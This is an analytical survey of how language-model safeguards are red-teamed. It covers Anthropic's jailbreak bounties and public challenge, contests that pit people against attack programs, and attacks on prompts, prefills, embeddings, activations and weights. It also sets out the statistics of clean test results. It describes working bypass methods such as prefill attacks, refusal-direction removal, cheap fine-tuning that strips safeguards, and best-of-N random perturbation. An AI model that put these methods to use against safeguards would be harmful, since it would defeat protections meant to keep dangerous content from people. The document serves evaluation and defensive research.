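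One argument against testing with an unlimited attacker is that real attackers have limited time and resources. If one defence takes an hour to break and another takes 100 hours, both fail such a test, yet the second would stop many more people. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this, since they consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A company can also watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers, which makes a long search for a working attack riskier.

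Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Testing against an unlimited attacker is the right way to check a claim that a defence is robust, while a company deciding whether to install the defence needs to know how much more effort an attack would take. By that measure, some of these defences still do badly. The median successful search against Gemini took 13 queries with no defence and 14 with Spotlighting. MELON did better with GPT-5 Mini, raising the median from 58 to 110. These figures leave out searches that failed. The first attacker's effort can also understate the danger, because anyone can copy a jailbreak once its finder has posted it.

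### Bounties for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic used human effort as its main measure when it tested the safeguard classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples for each kind. They then trained one classifier to screen what users send and another to screen the model's answer as it appears, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.

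The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every request in a subject. Sharma and colleagues think these matter most because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions in a row. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

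The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the half-detail standard, and none answered more than five in full detail. Sharma and colleagues paid a total of $95,000.

Many of the best reports relied more on weaknesses in the grader than on weaknesses in the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. One report seemed at first to describe a universal attack, but a software error had let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

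The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed by 23.7%. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. People had spent the 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, and the practical version was at first tested only with automated attacks.

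Willison (2025) objected to the target of the bounty. A jailbreak that works on some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap, and a headline about universal jailbreaks hides it. Sharma and colleagues have an argument for their choice, based on a simple model of a process with many steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten independent steps and partial answers are worthless, the chance of getting through all of them is

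0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. In reality partial answers are worth something, an attacker can try again, and some steps are easy to look up elsewhere. The calculation supports giving priority to universal jailbreaks, but Willison is right that partial ones should appear in the results, and the paper does report them.

### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 had passed the first question, so the count apparently excludes people who failed it.

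Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first entrant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. A second was borderline, because its prompt had to include parts of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

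The challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants almost immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a real product it could have updated them when someone broke through. Even so, the result shows that a system can withstand several days of public attack and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

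### Later versions

Anthropic moved its invited red teamers to newer models during 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems from this period. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals in ordinary use |
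|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The original output classifier did not receive the user's message, so it could miss an answer written in a code that only the message explained. More training alone might not have fixed this. A classifier that reads both the message and the answer can link the two, but it costs more to run, so the later systems use it only on suspicious conversations. In the final system, a probe reads activations that the guarded model computes anyway and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

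Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a large and easily verified saving in computation, with the added computation falling from 23.7% to roughly 1%. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two rates come from different measurements. In the table above, the first system refused 0.073% of ordinary traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

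The gain in robustness is less certain because the final system has only one vulnerability to count. If it were as weak as the first system, 198,000 queries should have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would be

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

or 12%. The four systems also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed half the questions and the rewards along the way. On the other hand, they had raised the top prize to $35,000 and given participants old questions and grading guides to practise on, which should have made the later systems easier to break.

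The results for universal jailbreaks were similar. Participants found four for the first system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the second, after 100 hours. They found none for the third, but experts working outside the bounty succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The prototype withstood more than twice as many hours in the original bounty, and the experts' success against the third system shows that a bounty can miss jailbreaks that a more determined attacker would find. Anthropic continues to pay for universal jailbreaks of its current products.

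### People and programs compared

Nasr and colleagues made the closest comparison between human attackers and a program. They ran a competition with more than 500 participants alongside their automated attacks. Participants wrote prompt injections for AI agents without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence. The top seven won prizes ranging from $8,000 to $250. The researchers could compare the participants' results with those of their search program in 29 scenarios.

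At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. But this compares one run of the program with the best result from up to several hundred people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The most successful reached 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Most of the human advantage therefore came from the number of people trying. Nasr and colleagues think the program would also improve a good deal with several independent runs, because its results varied widely between runs.

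Competitions are a poor way to measure attack success rates. When the PromptGuard detector protected Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% when the model had no defense. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and what they had already learned. Beginners and people who submit the same attack repeatedly also lower the average success rate.

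A more recent competition has the same difficulty. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on 464 people who attacked 13 models from nine developers, including models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families, on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 8,648 successful attacks. This was 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks submitted but 3.2% of the 271,588 chats, because participants could practise before submitting. The competition concerned prompt injections, so neither rate applies to jailbreaks.

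Human red teaming costs more than automated attacks, though not as much as one might expect. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers less than $2 per conversation. Anthropic's $95,000 bounty paid an average of about $20 per estimated hour, and its public challenge about $15. Most participants earned little or nothing, however, and these averages exclude the cost of the staff who ran the programmes and checked the reports. By comparison, finding a jailbreak for Vicuna, a much weaker target, cost about three cents with the automated method PAIR.

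None of these studies measured whether people or programs find more varied attacks on the same model, a comparison that Ganguli and colleagues left for later work. Payments affect what people look for. Workers paid by the conversation reused templates, and the bounty for universal jailbreaks drew strategies meant to work on every question. Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which kept people refining attacks after the first success but favoured short ones. The choice of questions also affects the results. In the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and four answered the hardest.

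Attack programs are clearly easier to repeat than human competitions. A developer can run the same program with the same budget on next month's model, whereas participants in a second competition would remember what worked in the first. The developer can save and replay the participants' prompts, but the prompts then have all the weaknesses of a fixed test.

Many attackers now mix human and automated methods. Some participants in the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty used other language models to develop their attacks, and the experts who broke the third system combined their own skill with automated tools.

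## Experiments comparing prompts with other attack surfaces

An attack surface is any part of a system that an attacker can change, and a language model has at least seven. Ordinary users and most outside red teamers can change only the text that a model receives, but someone who runs a model on their own computer can change much more. Researchers compare attack surfaces partly to find out how much worse a model could behave than it does in prompt tests.

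### Seven surfaces, in order of access

Anyone with a chat window can enter a readable prompt, so a successful attack proves that an ordinary user could get the harmful completion. Failed attempts are only weak evidence that users can't get it, since the next prompt might work.

An attacker who optimises tokens needs gradients from the model's weights or at least the model's output scores, which some services return. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* combines these scores with a hand-written template and reports a 100% success rate on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several open models, with GPT-4 as the judge. A success shows that some string of text gets the harmful answer, though perhaps no person would type it.

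A third surface is the start of the model's answer. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first few tokens of the answer, and the model continues as if it had written them. Anyone who runs a model locally can do this, and some companies' interfaces allow it too. If the attack succeeds, the model's refusal depended on how its answer began, the weakness Qi and colleagues identified.

The fourth surface is the sampling settings, such as the temperature. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) classes an attack that changes only these settings as white-box, although some services let users adjust them. *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (2024) tested its own attack prompts at a high temperature and counted a request as a success if any of three answers was harmful. Every request succeeded on both Llama-2 and ChatGPT. Such a success shows that the model was likely, but not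 certain, to refuse.

The other three surfaces are inside the model. The first is the input embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. An attacker who has the model's weights can set these numbers to values that match no word. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) used this method to make Llama-2-7B-Chat begin its answer to every request in a standard set by agreeing to it. This took an average of 8.8 passes through the model, orders of magnitude fewer than token-level attacks needed. Such an attack doesn't transfer directly to other models, because each has its own embeddings. It shows that the model can still produce the requested content, but not that any text would make it do so.

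An attacker can also change the activations at later layers, for example by removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. If such an attack succeeds, it shows that the model still had the harmful knowledge it had refused to share.

The deepest attack surface is the model's weights. An attacker can usually change them only if the developer has published them, but some companies let customers fine-tune closed models. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used these services to remove the safeguards from models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at an average cost of $50 per training run. Two of the three services screened the training data. Because fine-tuning produces a different model, a successful attack of this kind is the weakest evidence of how the original would respond to a prompt. If very little training is enough to elicit an ability, however,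 the original probably already had it.

Attacks on the first two surfaces are input-space attacks, and attacks on the last three are tampering attacks. Prefilling and sampling settings don't fit neatly into either group.

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes white-box attacks as a hierarchy in which deeper access allows stronger and longer-lasting attacks. Experiments comparing attacks on several surfaces of the same model partly support this.

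### The same models attacked in different places

*Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt and activation attacks unusually closely. The researchers trained a linear probe to estimate the probability that a model represents an instruction as malicious. Their activation attack shifts the model's activations just far enough to make this probability very low, while their prompt attack searches for text that lowers it.

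They tested both attacks and several older ones on two Llama-2 chat models. The table shows the share of requests that received an answer GPT-4 judged both harmful and useful, first for 50 requests from AdvBench and then for 50 from StrongREJECT.

| What the attack changes | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, written by people (DeepInception) | 10%, 8% | 4%, 12% |
| Optimised tokens (GCG) | 10%, 16% | 10%, 16% |
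| Prompt, found with the probe | 44%, 40% | 28%, 46% |
| Input embeddings | 40%, 38% | 50%, 28% |
| Activations | 92%, 96% | 96%, 98% |

Changing the activations worked more than twice as often as the best prompt attack, possibly because a prompt can produce only activations that some text leads to. The prompt search may also have missed better prompts. The embedding attack did much worse here than in the test by Schwinn and colleagues, who counted agreeable openings, rather than useful answers, as successes and noticed that some answers got stuck repeating a phrase.

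The gap was even larger on a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had trained to forget harmful knowledge. The best input-space attack got past its refusals 8% of the time, so prompt tests alone would have made the forgetting look nearly complete, but the activation attack succeeded 97% of the time. Both rates come from searching the responses for refusal phrases, which is a poor way to judge success, but the average harmfulness scores also differed widely, at 1.3 and 4.7 out of 5.

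Prompt attacks also produced worse-written answers. GPT-4 found language flaws in 42% to 58% of the answers to the probe-guided prompts, compared with at most 10% of the answers produced by the activation attack. Murphy and colleagues likewise argue that jailbreaks rarely preserve a model's abilities. That may no longer be true of the best prompts. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after testing 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced red teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Earlier studies had relied mainly on attacks from academic papers.

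Deeper access to a model does not always help an attacker. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open models from six providers on 179 clearly harmful requests, using 23 kinds of prefilled opening with five versions of each. An answer counted only if two judge models both rated it substantially helpful to an attacker. The researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, to match the 23 × 5 prefilled attempts.

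DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the plain requests, so an attack could raise that rate only a little. Other large models mostly refused the plain requests, but prefilling raised the success rate to nearly 100% on nearly all of them. The most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, gave harmful answers to 75% of the requests with prefilling. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

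Struppek and colleagues then tested three of these models with weights that other people had edited to remove refusals. The edited Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78% of requests, and the edited gpt-oss-120b to 98%, about the same as with prefilling. The weight edit was the more efficient attack, since each edited model had only five attempts per request, but its answers were not always better. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a judge model preferred the edited model's answers in 92% of comparisons, but for gpt-oss-120b it preferred the prefilled answers in 87%.

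### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether tampering can reveal anything about attacks that nobody has invented yet. If it can, developers of closed models should also tamper with their own models, even though users can't tamper with them.

The researchers worked mainly with "unlearned" models, which developers have trained to lose certain knowledge. They applied eight published unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and saved eight versions from each training run. With one more model released by other researchers, this made

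8 × 8 + 1 = 65

versions. They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. An attack succeeded to the extent that it raised the model's score. These attacks are not jailbreaks in the strict sense, because the models appeared not to know the answers rather than refusing to give them.

A model could score badly on biology simply because training had ruined it, so the researchers also measured general ability with three other tests. Their unlearning score is

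(loss of biology score − loss of general ability) / (original biology score − score from guessing)

A perfect method would score 1. The best one, representation rerouting, cut the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, which gives

(0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 0.96

Each model faced 11 attacks, and each attack had to work across all the questions. Of the five input-space attacks, two optimised tokens using gradients, one searched for probable text, one was a variant of PAIR, and one was a sentence written by a person. The six tampering attacks changed the embeddings, changed activations at a later layer, pruned the least important weights, or fine-tuned the model in one of three ways. One kind of fine-tuning, which Che and colleagues call benign, used ordinary text unrelated to biology. The other two used biology papers. One of these adjusted all the weights,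 and the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

The table gives biology scores for the best version from each method.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
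| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Input-space attacks raised the score by at most 14 percentage points, while fine-tuning recovered most of the lost knowledge for every method except TAR. However, the TAR model's writing was often not fluent. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points. One step on such papers can't have taught the model much about weapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

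The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input-space attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The researchers then tried an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had developed privately. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked, so it better represents an unforeseen attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

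These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Input-space attacks barely worked on most of the models, so fine-tuning could outperform them with only modest success. The versions also come from only nine training runs, and versions from the same run probably resemble one another.

### What the attacks have in common

Che and colleagues also asked whether the 11 attacks exploit 11 separate weaknesses. Each model's results on the 11 attacks can be treated as a point in 11-dimensional space. If every attack exploited the same weakness, the points would lie along a line. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three directions accounted for 89% of the variation. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

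That conclusion may be too strong. Fine-tuning raised scores by tens of points, while many input-space attacks raised them by only a few. The researchers weighted the models by their unlearning scores but apparently did not put the attacks on a common scale. If results for one attack spread ten times as widely as those for another, they contribute 100 times as much variance. Three components could therefore describe fine-tuning well but miss much of the difference between prompt attacks. The first component mainly separates the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the other nine.

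The success rates of pairs of input-space attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so a model that was vulnerable to one was usually vulnerable to the others. The success of embedding changes, activation changes, pruning and benign fine-tuning also correlated with that of input-space attacks, though generally less closely. Only pruning and benign fine-tuning clearly correlated with the institute's private attack.

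The tampering attacks whose success best tracked that of prompts were mostly mild. Strong tampering attacks were mostly more successful than prompts. An evaluator might want to use both mild and strong attacks.

### How much tampering improves a prediction

Tampering attacks may help a developer who already runs prompt tests predict how vulnerable a model is to other prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used linear regression to predict the success of the best input-space attack on each model from the results of a few other attacks. They tested each prediction on models from an unlearning method that was left out when fitting the regression. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 with four input-space attacks as predictors, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

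Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the prediction explains:

0.77² ≈ 0.59 and 0.83² ≈ 0.69

The gain is about ten percentage points, the top of the 5-to-10-point range that the paper's appendix gives for predictor sets of different sizes.

Some of this gain may be luck. In each case the researchers report the best set of predictors, and adding the tampering attacks gave them many more sets to choose from. There are 5 ways to pick four attacks from five, but 330 ways to pick four from 11. The best of 330 sets tends to look better than the best of 5, even if the extra attacks carry no useful information.

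Che and colleagues suspect, on the contrary, that their test understates the benefit. The two most effective input-space attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, work in similar ways, so the success of one predicts the success of the other well, but a new attack might resemble neither. Both points seem right, and they leave the size of the benefit uncertain. Tampering helped to predict the success of the best input-space attack, but it did not consistently help to predict the average success of such attacks.

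### Nine models trained to refuse

The researchers repeated the experiment with actual jailbreaks on nine models that other developers had derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to answer everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input-space attacks on the first eight models but not on the ninth.

The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of the five input-space attacks. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only nine models, too few to show a moderate correlation reliably. Nine models are also too few for the component analysis to mean much, although three components accounted for 96% of the variation.

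The researchers also used Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs. Tampering results correlated well with Cascade's success, but tampering did not generally beat it. Cascade is the most capable automated conversational attacker in the study, and the closest to the human red teamers who defeated so many defences. Fine-tuning looked like a safe overestimate of what ordinary input-space attacks could achieve, but it did not reliably overestimate Cascade, which should worry anyone who relies on fine-tuning as a cautious test.

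### From a lower bound to a cautious estimate

The case for tampering tests starts from the fact that a model's worst behaviour is the worst response it would give to any possible input. A test covers only some inputs, so

worst result found ≤ worst result possible

This holds however good the testers are, because trying more prompts can only raise the left side.

Nor can testers close the gap by trying every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive

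100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

different inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than there are particles in the known universe. Most of these are gibberish, but the readable ones are still much too numerous to test.

Another premise is that an attacker who can change weights or activations has more options than one who can only write prompts. Che and colleagues compare testing against this stronger attacker to structural engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times the load they expect. If a model still doesn't produce dangerous content after someone has altered its weights, a prompt alone probably won't make it do so either.

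That premise is true of unlimited tampering, but evaluators learn nothing from unlimited tampering, because enough training data could teach a harmless model almost anything. Testers therefore use only a small amount of fine-tuning, which is not logically guaranteed to do better than every prompt. Whether it usually does has to be tested by experiment. The results on 64 and 60 of the 65 models support the claim for the input-space attacks tested, but the comparison with Cascade is evidence against it.

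Resistance to tampering is therefore more reassuring than resistance to prompts. But testers nearly always find that models are vulnerable to tampering, and that result is harder to interpret. With representation rerouting, for example, the best input-space attack reached a biology score of 0.28, but tampering reached 0.66. A developer who assumed the higher figure would be cautious, perhaps far too cautious. The comparison with engineering fails here because an engineer knows how many times the expected load a test applies, while there is no common scale for prompts and weight changes.

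### Objections and practical uses

Outsiders can't tamper with a closed model, which limits who can run the test. But its developers have full access and can share it with an evaluator, and they can tamper without publishing the result. With an open model, anyone can run the test. Even so, according to Che and colleagues, Meta reported no tampering in the red teaming it did before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

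Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what attackers could do by modifying the model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that testers of an open model should consider how attackers could feasibly modify it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reduce refusals to nearly zero, then trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity.

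On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it outscored human experts. Testing the released model with prompts alone would have measured its refusals rather than its knowledge. Overall, the modified model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and an internal advisory group concluded that it had not reached the company's "High" level of risk in either field.

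Wallace and colleagues also used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests to estimate the most someone could get by jailbreaking the ordinary o3. This applies the argument for tampering to a closed model. The estimate leaves out safeguard classifiers and account bans, so it probably overstates what an attacker could get from the finished product.

A more fundamental objection is that prompts and weight changes may work through different mechanisms. Che and colleagues acknowledge this, and their weaker correlations for tampering are consistent with it. A developer who breaks a model by fine-tuning it may learn little about which prompts would break it or how to defend against them.

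Fine-tuning can't be the only test of whether a model resists tampering. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two defences built to resist fine-tuning, SEAM and TAR. They attacked both by removing the refusal direction from the weights, which requires no training. With SEAM, the rate of harmful answers to HarmBench requests rose from 1% to 93% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With TAR, it rose from 29% to 33% in one table and to 77% in another, and the paper does not explain the difference.

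The 93% comes from trying 96 versions of the edit on each request and counting the request as a success if any version worked, while the 1% comes from a single attempt without an edit. Five versions chosen in advance on separate requests still gave 90%, so the extra attempts explain little of the difference. Prefilling had a much smaller effect in this study, usually adding fewer than ten percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter models, but this may be because the prefilling attack was weak. Kuo and colleagues used one generic opening, a type that averaged under 20% in the study by Struppek and colleagues, whose best type averaged 74%.

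Results for embedding attacks disagree similarly. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that these attacks caused harmful behaviour more efficiently than fine-tuning and recovered information that models had supposedly forgotten. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered more and needed far less computation. Most of their fine-tuning runs took 1 to 16 training steps (they say all did, but their appendix lists some with as many as 50), compared with 600 for an embedding attack. They limited the size of the changes to the embeddings and used one set of changes for all questions, whereas Schwinn's earlier attack on Llama-2 did not limit their size.

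### Tests on other and larger models

All the models in the study by Che and colleagues derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a weakness specific to that model could explain the results. Later studies have tested parts of the finding more widely.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. They searched for the most damaging version of each attack on each model, but counted only versions that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without this rule, an attack can make a model look dangerous while destroying much of its general ability. For example, unrestricted fine-tuning cut the general score of Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%.

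Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, and each model's most harmful result scored above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale. Fine-tuning attacks were the strongest, while the embedding attack was relatively weak on the larger models in this group. Even harmless fine-tuning made models somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests.

A smaller test extended the result to larger models, with the same kind of fine-tuning at each size:

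| Family | About 8 billion parameters | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |

Larger models were no safer than smaller ones, as with prefilling. Most of the seven published defences that Hossain and colleagues rebuilt also gave no protection. After the researchers tuned them, Booster and a version of TAR gave some protection against a weakened attack, but neither did much against the full-strength one. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, seriously damaged the Llama models' general ability but left most of the harmfulness in place.

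These results confirm that tampering works on many models, but they don't establish that its success predicts the success of prompt attacks. *TamperBench* and the larger-model experiments include no prompt attacks for comparison. The closest evidence comes from Murphy and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to respond to particular jailbreak prompts. Prompts that worked better on the original model also tended to do more damage after fine-tuning. This suggests a link between the two attack surfaces, but the study compared prompts on a given model rather than the vulnerability of different models, and few of the prompts worked well without fine-tuning. None of these studies repeated Che and colleagues' prediction test on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

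### Choosing a surface to test

Which attack surfaces a company should test depends on who might attack its model. A company that offers only a chat window most needs to test prompt attacks, and can use tampering to estimate what those tests missed. A company about to publish a model's weights has to test every surface, because it can't withdraw the model or add a classifier afterwards. The costs below come from experiments on different models, so they show only rough scale.

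| Surface | Who can reach it | Cost in published tests | Realism | What a success reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable prompt | Anyone | About three cents with PAIR on a weak model; 13 to 17 minutes for a skilled person | High for every model | An ordinary user could get the content |
| Optimised tokens | People with the weights or output scores; others by transfer | 1.8 hours per success with GCG on a weak model | Moderate, since filters can catch gibberish | Some text gets the content |
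| Start of the answer | People with the weights; users of some interfaces | Up to 115 attempts per request | High for open models | The refusal depended on its opening words |
| Sampling settings | People with the weights; users of some interfaces | From 3 to several hundred answers per request | High where users control the settings | The model refuses usually, but not always |
| Input embeddings | People with the weights | About 9 passes for one request; 600 for an attack that covers many | Open or stolen models only | The model can still produce the content, though perhaps not from any text |
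| Activations | People with the weights | 600 passes for an attack that covers many requests | Open or stolen models only | The knowledge survived behind the refusal |
| Weights | People with the weights; customers of fine-tuning services | About $50 per run on a closed model; millions of dollars in OpenAI's worst case | High for open models; possible for some closed ones | The ability is present, or the model can quickly learn it |

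## Theory and statistics of attacks not yet found

When a red team finds no harmful completions, what it can conclude depends on how many prompts it sent and how it chose them. It can use statistics to set an upper limit on the failure rate, but only under assumptions that attackers tend to break.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to a share p of some population of prompts. Testers draw n prompts at random and see no harmful answers. The chance of such a clean result is

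(1 − p)ⁿ

With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. If there are no failures in 300 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. With none in 3,000, it is about 0.1%.

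Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for side effects.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public benchmarks. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 313 of StrongREJECT's requests 73% of the time, and all 520 of AdvBench's 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the study's eight test sets has 2,100. For a failure rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large.

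The bound also requires a count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may be rounded, and that developers count different things. One OpenAI result it examined came from repeated runs of a single task, while one Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times.

### When the attacker chooses the prompts

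The 3/n bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that later prompts will come from the same population as the test prompts. This may be roughly true of ordinary users, but an attacker looks for the prompts that work. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always succeeds and the rest never do. A random sample of 1,000 will miss it 90% of the time, and the testers will correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3%. An attacker who finds that prompt, or copies it from a forum, will succeed every time.

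Attempts that build on earlier ones, or nearly copy them, aren't independent either.

The same reasoning applies to human effort. If people discovered universal jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, the 1,736 hours that Anthropic's red-teamers spent without finding one would put the rate below 3/1,736, or about one per 580 hours, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to people like those red-teamers, not to the outside experts who broke the previous system.

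### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. A clean run of 300 prompts can barely rule out a failure rate that high. To be 95% confident that an attacker with N attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, testers need to show that p is below about 0.051/N. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 58 × N clean attempts, or more than 580,000 for an attacker who makes 10,000.

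This calculation works only if the attempts differ. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the difference can come only from randomness in how the attacker writes the prompt or in how the target or its defence responds. Sending one prompt 100 times to a model at temperature zero is essentially a single attempt.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a program that repeatedly sends a request with random changes to its characters. They used 159 HarmBench requests and checked every apparent success by hand, since a judge that makes occasional mistakes will eventually report a false success on almost any request. With 10,000 attempts per request, the program succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending each request to Claude once, unchanged, succeeded on 0.6%.

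On three leading models, random changes to the request raised the success rate within 500 attempts to between 3.5 and 22 times the rate from resending the plain request. Luck also played a part, because a prompt that had succeeded once produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when it was sent again.

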